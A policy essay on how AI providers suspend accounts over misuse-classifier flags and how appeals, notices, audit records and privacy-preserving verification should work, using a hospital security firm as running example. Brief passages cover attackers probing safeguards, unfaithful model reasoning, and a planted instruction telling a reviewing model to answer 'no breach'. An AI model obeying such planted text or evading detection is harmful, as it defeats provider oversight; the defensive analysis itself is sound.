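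In the United States, a proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to a machine's output when no expert testifies about it. The proposal responds to worries that AI evidence could escape those standards, and the federal judiciary took public comments on it until February 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Courtroom*. Utah's rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

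### Proving that the classifier was reliable

When a user gives a plausible reason to doubt a flag, the provider should have to show that the classifier was reliable. *Miller* and the British presumption support the opposite rule, but a suspended user is even less able than a subpostmaster to find faults in a system someone else controls. *Lowers* more sensibly puts the burden on the side that relies on the technology. Chakrabarti's amendment suggests how to keep that burden manageable, since the provider would not have to prove anything about the many bans that nobody contests.

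In *Brillhart*, two witnesses were enough to prove that hash matching was reliable. Proving that a classifier is reliable takes more evidence, because its accuracy varies with the subject and most of its flags can be false. The provider should produce the error rate of the version that raised the flag, measured on work like the user's. For the security firm, that work is penetration testing.

If the provider can't produce such evidence, it could still reasonably restrict the account temporarily because of the flag and investigate. It should not ban the user permanently without further evidence, such as a complaint from the owner of an attacked network. An exact match to an image that a trained person has confirmed can justify an immediate ban, as long as somebody opens the user's file if the user appeals.

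A protective order, or a confidentiality agreement outside court, is enough when the dispute is about how the classifier works and the user's expert can really test it. Reading the source code would reveal much less than it did for the New York DNA program, so the expert would need to run the same version of the classifier on chosen examples. For example, the expert could submit the tester's two questions with and without the hospital's written permission and see whether the score changed. The provider could limit the number of attempts and forbid the expert to tell the firm which wording escaped detection.

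Confidential access is not enough if the provider has deleted that version of the classifier or if the user can't afford an expert. A hobbyist with a $20 subscription won't hire one, so an independent expert would have to test the classifier on behalf of many users. Testing the classifier also can't show whether the hospital had agreed to the security firm's work.

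## What the provider should tell the suspended user

To show that the hospital agreed to the test, the security firm first has to know which work the provider objects to.

### What users are told now

A user banned by OpenAI may first see a login message that the account "has been deleted or deactivated". OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* says that people who deleted their own accounts see the same message, and advises users to look for an email, including in the spam folder. OpenAI says on another help page that the notice of a closure contains the reason, but that reason may be only two words long.

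tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, reports losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". This is one user's unconfirmed account. tanwe recruits people for security jobs and had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to sort them. The résumés mentioned penetration testing and "exploit development", which means writing software that takes advantage of a weakness. tanwe appealed and received a form reply that upheld the ban and ruled out further appeals. tanwe concluded that no person had reviewed the case, though a person can also send a form reply. An OpenAI representative then moved the matter to a support ticket, and the thread doesn't give the outcome.

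The résumés plausibly triggered the classifier, but tanwe had to guess that. If the classifier had fired on something else, such as requests from a thief using the account, tanwe's appeal would have addressed the wrong accusation. The guess was fairly easy because little else in a recruiter's conversations is likely to concern hacking. The hospital's security firm can learn almost nothing from the same label, since most of its work looks like cyber abuse. Category labels are therefore least informative for the people the classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

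An appeal may not produce a better explanation. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another unconfirmed post, a developer reports receiving a warning while using Codex and explaining the whole project on appeal. According to the post, the reply did not identify the prompt at issue, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future.

Users report similar notices from Anthropic. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes a suspension email about "suspicious signals" and a possible breach of the policy on supported countries. That notice at least names a rule, so a user can respond with proof of address. No AI Lockout, an anonymous website, describes a user whose first notice mentioned suspicious signals but no particular policy. The final reply, weeks later, cited the usage policy without saying which part. Staff at the agricultural company alpinisme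 described wondered whether they had lost access over conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites.

Unhappy users wrote all of these posts, so they don't show how common vague notices are. But OpenAI's own documentation allows very vague ones. *Safety*, a reference page for developers, lists what a machine-readable notice of a warning or deactivation contains: a case number, the time, an identifier for whoever it concerns, the type of notice and a reason, which can be blank. It has no field for the flagged requests. OpenAI has already built a way to point customers to particular requests, because its alerts about AI agents that may have exceeded their instructions use a different format, which identifies the request and the response.

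Anthropic released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in public beta in November 2026. When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its own storage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the case contains no prompts or responses, so its usefulness to the customer depends on whether it identifies the requests involved.

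### Four notices for the security firm

Suppose the firm's ten testers each have 40 conversations with the model per working day, and the firm has kept its records for the past 22 working days. It has 8,800 conversations. The provider could send any of these notices:

| Detail | Text of the notice | Conversations to search |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | "We have suspended your account because it broke our rule against cyber abuse." | 8,800 |
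| Rule and time window | "We have suspended your account for suspected cyber abuse between Monday 9 and Thursday 12 November." | 1,600 |
| Pointers to the interactions | "We have suspended your account because of request 4417 (Monday, 10:42) and request 6038 (Thursday, 15:10). Together they suggest an attempt to enter a network without permission and stay there." | 2 |
| Reasons and score | The previous notice, plus: "The two requests scored 0.93, and our threshold is 0.90. The question about security tools raised the score most." | 2 |

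If the provider tells a suspended security firm only which rule it allegedly broke, the firm can only deny the accusation or describe its business in general terms, and a gang posing as a security firm could do either equally well.

The time window lets the firm check who was working that week, which clients had signed contracts, and whether anyone had logged in from an unfamiliar place. The firm still has to search 1,600 conversations, most of them about breaking into something. If the provider instead named two particular hours, the firm would have about 100 conversations to read, which one person could do in a day or two.

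The provider could also identify the tester by a code, without knowing who the person is. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a code to each end user's requests, made by hashing an email address or internal user name. If the firm did this for its testers, a notice giving the code and the four-day window would leave it 160 conversations to check.

The third notice is the first that the firm can properly answer, because it includes the request numbers. The firm looks up the two requests, asks the tester about them and finds the hospital's written permission. The provider can send this notice without reading anything, because a request number contains none of the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the same procedure for alerts about agents, in which customers match the numbers to their own records. The procedure works only if the customer has kept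 those numbers.

The sentence about entering a network doesn't require a person to read the evidence either. The provider can write a description in advance for each kind of suspected conduct, and the software can insert it. OpenAI's agent alerts contain a standard description like this, but it may be blank when the customer has zero data retention. These customers need it most, since no one at OpenAI can look up the request and explain.

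A person with an ordinary subscription is unlikely to have request numbers, so a date and a link to the conversation would be more useful. The link must still work after the ban. Anthropic lets people on its individual plans log in after a usage policy ban to export their data, but may restrict the export depending on the violation. If it withholds the flagged conversation, the user has to answer from memory.

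The fourth notice hardly helps the firm defend itself. The firm can answer the accusation of unauthorised access with a contract with the hospital, whatever the score was. The score would matter mainly if the firm challenged the classifier's reliability.

### Whether the details help attackers

OpenAI warns of bad actors who "repeatedly probe safeguards" and coordinate across accounts. The third notice would help such people. If a gang had made 200 requests from an account, it would learn from a bare ban only that something in the account's activity had given it away, while the pointers would narrow this to two requests.

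However, providers often already reveal which requests they flagged. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer with zero data retention may receive an error as soon as the software classifies a request as suspicious, sometimes partway through the answer. An attacker who receives that error knows which request caused it, so naming that request in a suspension notice a week later tells them little more. The objection is stronger when each request went through and only the combination raised a flag, because the notice then reveals which requests the software connected. Even so, OpenAI plans to send business customers full alerts about such patterns, so it has apparently accepted at least some of this risk.

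A provider can reduce the risk by separating the facts the user already knows from those they don't. The user knows what they typed, when, and whose network they were using. Naming these facts reveals what caught the provider's attention, but not how its software works. The user doesn't know the score, the threshold, which features of the text raised suspicion, or how the provider recognises that several accounts belong together. An attacker could use those details on their next account or share them with others. They also help an honest user least, so the provider can leave them out of the notice without making the appeal much less fair.

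Accounts suspended for suspected coordination need a slightly different notice, because the accusation may concern who runs the account rather than what one person typed. The provider could write, "We believe that the same people run this account and others we have closed", without revealing how it linked the accounts. A freelancer who works in a shared office could then explain who else uses its network. If the provider wrote only "suspicious signals", the freelancer would have no reason to mention the office.

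Someone who received a full notice, appealed and lost has a weaker claim to another full explanation after doing the same thing again. But the provider should identify repeat offenders by counting confirmed breaches, not flags, since one misunderstanding can produce dozens of flags. If it bans a new account because it thinks the owner is a previous offender, it should tell the owner, because it may be wrong and the owner may be able to prove that with a passport.

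On the most dangerous subjects, a detailed notice could reveal which information matters, as well as help people avoid detection. If a person asks 20 questions about a disease and the provider identifies the one that led to the suspension, the notice may confirm that this question was the important one. It is safer to describe the rule and the period broadly, as long as somebody independent can examine the details left out.

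Providers could measure how much the pointers help attackers. In a low-risk category such as spam, a provider could send pointers to a random half of the accounts it suspends and its usual notice to the rest. If the first group later returned and escaped detection no more often than the second, the case for vague notices in that category would be weak. The comparison would be only a rough guide, because it would miss offenders who returned without being recognised, and it wouldn't settle the question for cyberattacks.

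### Explanations written by a model

Software could write a much fuller notice than a standard sentence. OpenAI's agent alerts can include "a generated explanation", which is temporarily available to eligible customers with zero data retention. Kath and colleagues describe language models that draft explanations of moderation decisions for users who appeal.

An explanation of why a classifier flagged a conversation may be a guess. If the classifier produces only a score and a second model then reads the conversation to explain the flag, the second model can only infer why someone might object to the text, because it has no record of what raised the score. An explanation from the classifier itself is somewhat better evidence, especially if it wrote its reasoning before its verdict, but that reasoning can also leave out what affected the verdict.

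In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, and exam questions differ from misuse investigations, but the result is a good reason to test a fluent explanation before accepting it.

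Models that explain abusive messages may also tone down or leave out the harmful words. Kath and colleagues cite research by Meguellati in which models frequently did this when explaining toxic messages. A provider that relied on such an explanation could tell the security firm that its conversation "raised safety concerns" without mentioning the question about remote access.

A provider can test an explanation by changing what it cites in the record and running the same version of the classifier again. Suppose the explanation cites the tester's question about security tools. If removing that question lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.35, the question mattered. If the score falls only to 0.91, still above the threshold of 0.90, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, because something else in the conversations was enough to raise the flag. The provider's software could run this test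 in the customer's storage or a secure enclave without showing anyone the text.

Until an explanation has passed such a test, the notice should label it as a software-written description of the conversation, not as the reason for the ban. The explanation can still help the firm find the right conversation, but a reviewer shouldn't reject the firm's appeal just because it didn't answer a point that a model made up.

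### A minimum notice

The third notice is a reasonable minimum for a suspension over misuse. It gives the firm enough information to instruct somebody to answer the allegations, which is roughly what the House of Lords required in *AF (No 3)*. It should quote the rule itself, because OpenAI's list of common reasons for deactivation has no entry for "cyber abuse".

The provider should also state in the notice whether a person has read the conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that its team "may review flagged content", so users like tanwe have to infer this from the style of the reply. If the provider relied on other evidence, such as a complaint from a network's owner, it should disclose that too, without naming the person who complained if they might face retaliation. It should also tell the user to save the flagged records immediately, give the date any stored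 copy will expire, and explain how to appeal.

Standard forms alone won't ensure that notices contain all this. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements of reasons from 25 platforms in the EU's public database of statements required by Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and the platforms may have told users more than they put in the database. Still, a provider could fill in every box without giving the security firm a reason it could contest.

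The provider may need to give less in a few cases:

- It may send a short standard notice to accounts opened in bulk for spam, provided that anyone who replies individually can get the full one.
- It may delay the pointers for a fixed period if the police ask it to, or if an attack is still under way.
- It may give only the rule and a broad period when identifying the question could help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties.
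- It may withhold how it connected a group of accounts, but not the fact that it believes they are connected.

The people who run the classifier shouldn't decide alone whether an exception to disclosure applies, because they would have to deal with any new attacks that disclosure enabled but wouldn't be harmed by a wrongful ban. An independent reviewer should approve the categories of exception in advance. In each case, the provider should record which fact it is withholding, what harm it expects from disclosure and when it will reconsider. The reviewer could check every exception that affects a business or involves a permanent ban, and a random sample of the rest. If Anthropic had used exceptions for 1% of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, there would have been 114,000 cases. Finding no unjustified secrecy in a random sample of 300 would give 95% confidence that the true rate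 was below about 1%.

If the reviewer rejects the provider's claim to an exception, the provider should either send the user the pointers to the conversations or stop using those conversations as evidence. Otherwise the provider would lose nothing by withholding the pointers, and it could claim an exception whenever an explanation was inconvenient.

### The record to keep with each flag

A later reviewer needs to know what the provider relied on when it suspended the account. Brandes points out that American courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it adds afterwards. If a provider reconstructs its reasons after the firm appeals, it could choose whichever reason looks strongest by then, and nobody could tell that it had.

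Brandes proposes ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, including which rule applied, what the decision doesn't establish and whether someone could repeat it. For a suspension over misuse, the software should save the following at the time of the flag, and add the decision and the notice when the provider acts:

| What to save | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The classifier's exact version, its written instructions and the threshold | To run the same test again |
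| The category and every score | To see whether the case was borderline |
| The number, time and hash of each interaction the software processed | To find the text and check that nobody has changed it |
| The wording of the rule on that date | To avoid judging the user by a later rule |
| Earlier warnings, complaints and account information that the provider used | To see whether anything supports the flag |
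| Who or what made the decision, when, and what they had seen | To tell whether a person read the conversations |
| Any generated explanation, with the model that wrote it | To test it against the classifier |
| The notice, and anything withheld from it with the reason | To check whether the user could answer and whether secrecy was necessary |

The record should also state what would reverse the decision, such as proof that the network's owner had agreed. If the provider has to write this down before it hears from the firm, it can't easily invent a new requirement after the firm sends that proof.

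None of these items requires the provider to keep a prompt or response. A generated explanation might quote one, in which case the explanation should stay in the customer's storage. The provider can therefore keep the rest of the record for longer than the 30 days that OpenAI's system keeps the encrypted conversations. The provider must also preserve the classifier.

A complete record can still be false. Brandes notes that no check on the record alone can detect this, and cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the audited party can't prove that nothing is missing. A provider could extend the idea behind Anthropic's tamper-proof access log by sending the customer a hash of the whole flag record on the day of the suspension. If the provider later produced a record with a different threshold or an extra complaint, its hash wouldn't match the one the customer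 received. Matching hashes wouldn't prove that the original entries were true, so the reviewer would still have to rerun the classifier and compare the result with the score on file.

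## What the user has to reveal in order to appeal

Suppose the provider sends the hospital's security firm the notice that names Monday's request 4417 and Thursday's request 6038. Within an hour the firm has found both conversations and the hospital's written permission. The provider still hasn't seen either conversation, so the firm has to decide whether to share them. It will probably lose the appeal if it doesn't, but if it does, some of its most sensitive work loses the protection the firm wanted from zero data retention.

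### What the security firm would expose

On Thursday the tester pasted an error log into the prompt to find out why a database query had failed, and the log contained the names and diagnoses of 40 patients. Under European data protection law, the firm may handle such data only on the hospital's documented instructions. If it sends the log to a reviewer to get its account back, it is using the data for its own purpose and becomes legally responsible for that use. American health privacy rules also limit a hospital's contractors to the uses their contracts allow. The provider's model has already processed the diagnoses, but nobody read them then, and the hospital may have agreed to the use of AI on the condition that nobody would.

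The network map and the list of security holes will be much less dangerous once the hospital repairs the holes. The firm could share the records fairly safely after the repairs, but waiting three weeks for them at $5,000 a day would cost it $105,000.

Legal privilege can also restrict what the user may reveal. Suppose the hospital expects patients to sue over an earlier data breach, and the tester pasted in a memo from the hospital's lawyers about which systems to examine. Privilege lets the hospital keep that memo from its opponents, and the firm has no right to waive it. If the hospital agreed to disclose the memo to help the firm, it could lose the privilege against everyone. Most American federal appeals courts have refused to let a client show a privileged document to one outsider and withhold it from others, even under a confidentiality agreement. English courts more readily accept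 disclosure for a limited purpose.

The provider could also pass the records to the police, or be ordered to. Before the appeal, it had only four words and some account data to hand over. OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2024) covers requests to preserve data and disclosure in emergencies. Even an honest firm may have reason to fear this, because a tester who accidentally strays onto a neighbouring network may have broken the law.

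The firm should decide in advance who may speak for it in an appeal. At Anthropic, a member of an organisation whose account is on hold can request a review with one click after logging in. A tester in a hurry to get back to work could explain a client's project before anyone has asked the client for permission.

### Whether sharing is a free choice

The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", and under its recitals consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment. Losing $5,000 a day is a detriment. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominant position does not by itself invalidate its users' consent, but is an important factor. The court also held that users must be free to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without giving up the service. If necessary, the company could charge an appropriate fee for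 an equivalent service without those uses. An AI provider could likewise offer a more private way to appeal, perhaps for a reasonable fee.

Even without consent, a provider could argue that it has a lawful basis for reading a freelance tester's conversations, because it has to read them to decide the appeal the tester asked for. Health data need a further justification. One exception covers legal claims, and the recitals extend it to out-of-court procedures, but it is uncertain whether an appeal to a private company counts. In any case, the firm cannot consent for the 40 patients. It needs the hospital's agreement, and the hospital needs its own lawful basis.

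A firm is freer to refuse disclosure terms before it signs up than after a suspension, when it will accept almost anything. Providers should therefore put the disclosure methods in the contract, and the security firm should ask each client for permission to use them before a test begins.

### Whether refusal may count against the user

In American criminal trials, *Griffin v. California* (1965) forbids prosecutors to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. The rule is looser outside criminal trials. Rhode Island prison officials brought a disciplinary charge against a prisoner, Nicholas Palmigiano, for inciting a disturbance and warned him that his silence could count against him. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), partly because silence alone would not have been enough to find him guilty.

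The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Murray v United Kingdom* (1996). Police had found John Murray in a Belfast house where the IRA was holding an informer captive, and he would not explain what he was doing there. The court accepted that judges could count a defendant's silence against him when the evidence clearly called for an explanation, but could not convict him solely or mainly for it.

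A flag on a penetration tester's account calls for an explanation much less clearly than Murray's presence in that house did, because most such flags may be false. Unlike Murray, who was protecting himself, the firm would be protecting patients and a client. Courts generally draw no adverse inference when someone relies on legal privilege, because the privilege would otherwise give little protection. The firm's refusal to hand over the hospital's memo deserves the same treatment.

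How strongly a firm's refusal to share information suggests guilt depends on how many innocent firms would also refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 suspended firms are guilty and all 20 refuse to share anything.

| Innocent firms that refuse | Refusals by innocent firms | Refusals by guilty firms | Share of refusing firms that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 4 | 20 | 83% |

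If the only option is to send the provider everything, many innocent firms will refuse, and a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 20% to 33%. If there is a safe and cheap alternative, few innocent firms have a reason to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of guilt. The law professor Scott Peppet discussed the uncomfortable side of this in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Once people with nothing to hide start disclosing, anyone who refuses looks guilty, and eventually almost everyone has to disclose. Better privacy technology could therefore make disclosure in appeals less voluntary.

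If the firm refuses every reasonable method of verification, I think the provider may keep the existing restriction in place, but it should not treat the refusal as an admission or make the ban permanent without other evidence. If the firm refuses an intrusive method but offers a less intrusive one that would settle the same question, the provider should draw no inference from the refusal.

### Identity documents and selfies from adults misjudged to be minors

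Consumers already face a simpler form of the dilemma. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is. If the system classifies an adult as a minor, the account keeps working, but with extra limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. The adult can remove the limits through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the selfie or ID.

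TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users object more to having to "give more personal details to beat the accusation" than to the extra click. An adult who refuses this age check loses only some content and features. OpenAI also has a compulsory check and warns that it may deactivate the accounts of users who don't complete it. Customers in Italy have 60 days to complete it.

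An adult who refuses could lose more at Anthropic, which doesn't allow minors to use Claude. Its privacy policy, revised in June 2026, lets it ask existing users to prove their age if there are signs that they are under 18, according to SQ Magazine. The age-checking company Yoti runs these checks, with methods that include estimating age from a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists use by minors as one reason for banning accounts, so an adult mistaken for a minor may have to provide a selfie or lose the whole account.

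These checks still make for much easier appeals than the security firm's. A passport proves a user's age without revealing anyone else's secrets, and an outside company can read it and pass on only the answer. OpenAI also lets users cover the document number before uploading. Anthropic keeps more access for itself. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic's staff can open them, for example to review an appeal. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which seems to conflict with the promise on the same page that Anthropic uses the data only to confirm who people are.

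Using outside companies also carries risks. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord through a contractor, 5CA. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or trust and safety teams. Some had presumably sent their ID to dispute a decision about their age.

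Gioino also reports that researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. The files showed 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of faces with watchlists. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that this was interface code already on every user's device, and that clients don't necessarily need all the checks. That is a fair answer to the charge of a security breach, but someone who sends a selfie to prove their age still cannot easily tell which of the 269 checks the provider has ordered.

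Discord offers a method that reveals less. According to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, software on the user's device estimates age from the face and sends Discord only an age group. Such estimates will misjudge some 19-year-olds, who would still need a document.

### Proving that the records are genuine

If the user keeps the records, the provider can't tell whether a passage is missing. A gang could delete the sentence that names its victim before sending the rest. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record for businesses and that OpenAI doesn't present it as one. Gogia thinks zero data retention has only moved the forensic work to the customer.

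A hash can show whether anyone has edited a record, provided that the provider's system computes it at the time of the conversation:

1. The tester sends request 4417. The firm's software adds a long random number to it and keeps a copy of that number.
2. The provider's system answers, then computes a hash of the request number, the time, the prompt, the response and the random number. It stores the hash and discards the text and the random number.
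3. When the firm appeals, it gives a reviewer the text and the random number.
4. The reviewer computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If the firm has changed even a comma, the two will differ.

The random number protects the firm. Without it, an employee who suspected that a prompt contained only a particular patient's name could hash the name and look for a match.

Matching hashes don't show that the firm has handed over everything. Suppose the firm is guilty, and its account contains these four exchanges:

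| Day | What the tester did | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Asked about a weakness in the hospital's software | *h*₁ |
| Tuesday | Pasted in the hospital's permission and asked for a summary | *h*₂ |
| Wednesday | Asked how to destroy the hospital's backups | *h*₃ |
| Thursday | Asked about keeping remote access | *h*₄ |

The firm submits Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. All three hashes match, and the reviewer sees an ordinary penetration test. To prevent this, the provider has to fix the sequence as well. It can do so with a hash chain, in which each new value depends on the one before:

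$$c_n = H(c_{n-1} \,\|\, h_n)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, the bars mean joining the two values, and *c*₀ is an agreed starting value. The provider stores *c*₄. If the firm supplies only *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₄, the reviewer gets a different final value and knows that something is missing. The firm has to supply *h*₃ for the values to match, and this reveals that a third exchange took place but not what it contained. An honest firm might explain that Wednesday's work was for another client. The reviewer could then ask to check that explanation using one of the more private methods below.

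The chain has to include every exchange. OpenAI's system saves only those that a classifier flags or a rule samples, so a chain over only the saved records could leave out both Tuesday and Wednesday. Hashing every exchange takes little storage, since 8,800 hashes of 32 bytes each take up less than 300 kilobytes. The provider should also send the firm the chain's latest value every day, because otherwise the provider could insert or remove an exchange itself.

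A chain covers only one account, so it can't rule out that the firm asked about the backups from another account or used a different company's model. It also can't show that what the tester typed was true. If a gang pasted in a forged permission letter, the hash would prove only that it did so and when. To check the permission, somebody still has to call the hospital on a number that the firm didn't supply.

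### Ways to reveal less

With a chain in place, the firm doesn't have to choose between showing everything and showing nothing.

| Method | What the provider learns | What it can prove | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Everything except the blacked-out lines | What the tester asked, without the patients' details | The hidden lines may contain the offence |
| Flagged passages only | Two conversations | Whether an innocent reading of them is plausible | The context that condemns or clears the firm may be elsewhere |
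| Inspection on the firm's premises | Its inspector's conclusions | Whether the full record fits the permission | Expensive, and the inspector remembers what they read |
| Outside reviewer under a confidentiality duty | The reviewer's conclusions | The same, without provider staff seeing the text | An outsider still sees the secrets, and a court may order disclosure |
| Re-examination in a secure enclave | A verdict | That an agreed program reached this verdict on the original text | The program may be wrong and cannot call the hospital |

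The firm can redact part of a prompt and still prove the rest is genuine if the provider's system hashes each line separately, with its own random number, and then hashes the list of results. A single hash of the whole prompt wouldn't allow this, because blacking out a name would change it. If a prompt has twelve lines and three contain diagnoses, the firm hands over nine lines and three hashes. The reviewer can confirm that the nine are genuine and that the firm hid exactly three, but not that the three are medical. Removing names may not be enough to protect a patient's identity, since a rare disease and a date can reveal it. The firm would have less to hide if its software replaced patients' details with codes before they reached the model.

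Sharing only the flagged passages is quick and would suit a recruiter like tanwe, whose flagged text was apparently a stack of résumés. It suits the security firm less well, because the suspicion came from the combination of two requests and the best evidence in the firm's favour is Tuesday's exchange, which wasn't flagged. The firm should be free to add passages, and the reviewer should be able to use the chain to see how many exchanges lie between the shared passages.

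An inspector who visits the firm can read all four days in context and leave without a copy. The provider then has no file that a hacker could steal or a court could order it to preserve. If a day's visit costs $1,500, it is well worth paying for when a business is losing $5,000 a day, but not when someone has a $20 subscription. Screen sharing is cheaper, but the firm can't tell whether the inspector is photographing the screen.

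Some clients will not want anyone from the provider to read their secrets, on the premises or elsewhere. An outside reviewer could read the same material and also call the hospital, making this the most complete of the five checks. The hospital might accept an auditor it already uses. The memo from the hospital's lawyers should stay out of the review unless the lawyers agree to include it, because showing it even to an outside reviewer could end its legal privilege in an American court.

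Users reveal the least when their appeal is handled inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting the data's owner check that the program inside doesn't save or log anything. Without that check, the owner has to trust whoever runs the model. The protection must also cover the separate AI chips that do most of the calculation, because the text is sent to them.

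Such systems already run at scale. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes one that uses AMD and Nvidia hardware. But Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author believes in the technology, warns that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the attestation infrastructure does not work at scale. An audit may also leave out a crucial part. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute, but the audit did not cover the AMD-based platform that isolates the data.

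A single verdict of "breach", "no breach" or "cannot tell" reveals very little about the text, but repeated questions can reveal a lot, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The firm should therefore approve both the program and the number of runs. A gang could write in every conversation that the client has authorised the work and that any reviewing model should answer "no breach", and the hashes would match because the gang really did write that text.

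For the security firm, an accurate program would probably return "cannot tell", because the permission came from outside the conversation. The provider could use a narrower question instead. The hospital would send the enclave a list of the network addresses it had allowed the firm to attack, and the program would check whether the tester mentioned any others. Combined with a call to the hospital, a result of "none" would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the firm was innocent, and no person would have read a diagnosis.

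### Limits on later use of the records

The provider should promise these limits in the contract, because the firm cannot take the records back once a reviewer has read them.

OpenAI trains its models on API customers' data only if they opt in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Providers have an unusually strong reason to want appeal records, though, because engineers need confirmed false positives to correct a classifier. The provider can ask to use the firm's record, but only after it has decided the appeal, so that the firm doesn't think its answer will affect the result. The firm could also invent a conversation with the same features but no real patients in it.

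Unrelated breaches need a firmer rule. A reviewer reading 1,600 conversations from ten testers' four days of work could find something else, such as a tester asking for help with a fake reference for a friend. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court let the government compel a witness to testify as long as it used neither the testimony nor anything derived from it to prosecute that witness. The government also had to prove that its other evidence came from an independent source. A provider could similarly agree to bring no new charge based on what it learned in an appeal, except for a serious danger to life or conduct that is part of the original accusation. It could still act on a later flag or a victim's complaint, so a gang couldn't protect itself by confessing to everything in an appeal.

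Ordinary retention rules aren't strict enough for appeal records. OpenAI may keep its monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm, a condition that almost any dispute over misuse could meet. It also counts support requests as "system data", which excludes customer content, so it is unclear which rules apply to conversations that a customer attaches to one. A better rule would require the provider to delete the text 30 days after the final decision and keep only the hashes, the decision and the reasons, unless a court orders otherwise. The firm should also be able to see who has opened its records. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations access logs for retained data and could do the same for appeals.

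No contract can rule out reports that the law requires, such as those on apparent child sexual abuse. The provider should list these duties before the firm shares anything, and limit any voluntary reports to emergencies that threaten life. It should tell the firm about each report unless the law forbids this or it would put someone in danger. An outside reviewer may have other reporting duties. In Britain, for example, accountants must report suspected money laundering that they come across at work, so the firm should ask about the reviewer's profession before giving the reviewer access to the file.

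## Who should decide the appeal

Once the security firm has chosen how to show its records, someone has to judge what the tester typed, how far to trust the classifier on penetration testing, and whether the hospital agreed. Hardly anyone is well placed to judge all three.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | Independence | Access to evidence | Skill | Speed | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
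| The team that suspended the account | None | Everything the provider holds | Knows the rules and the classifier | Hours | Very low |
| A separate unit inside the provider | Limited | The same | The same | Days | Low |
| A second model | Depends on who built it and who runs it | Can read sealed records in a secure enclave | Good with text, but cannot check outside facts | Minutes | Cents |
| An ombudsperson | High, if the provider can't dismiss them | Whatever the contract lets them demand | Broad, with technical help | Weeks | Hundreds of dollars |
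| An outside dispute body | High | Whatever the two sides send | Varies | 65 days on average at the Appeals Centre | Hundreds of dollars |
| A court or arbitrator | High for a court, less certain for an arbitrator | A court can order people to produce evidence | Legal, with expert witnesses | Months or years | Thousands of dollars or more |

Apart from the 65 days, the times and costs are rough guesses.

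The team that suspended the account can answer fastest, but it would be judging its own decision. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, wants Meta to bar reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, and notes that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, recommended this in October 2025. A separate unit solves that problem, but its staff still have a reason to uphold doubtful bans. They work for a company that would suffer badly if it restored an attacker's account and the attacker then hacked a hospital, but would lose little by banning one honest customer.

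A second model is the only candidate in the table that could read the firm's records without any person seeing the patients' names. But models have a poor reputation as judges of appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people Meta's software has banned by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. A sensible compromise is to let the second model restore accounts but not issue the final rejection of an appeal. In the most dangerous categories, a person should confirm restorations too, because attackers can write their prompts to mislead the second model.

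An ombudsperson investigates complaints against an institution without working for the people who made the decision. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a useful model. Customers pay nothing, financial firms fund it through a levy and case fees, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. No AI provider has to submit to a similar service, so a provider would have to agree to one by contract.

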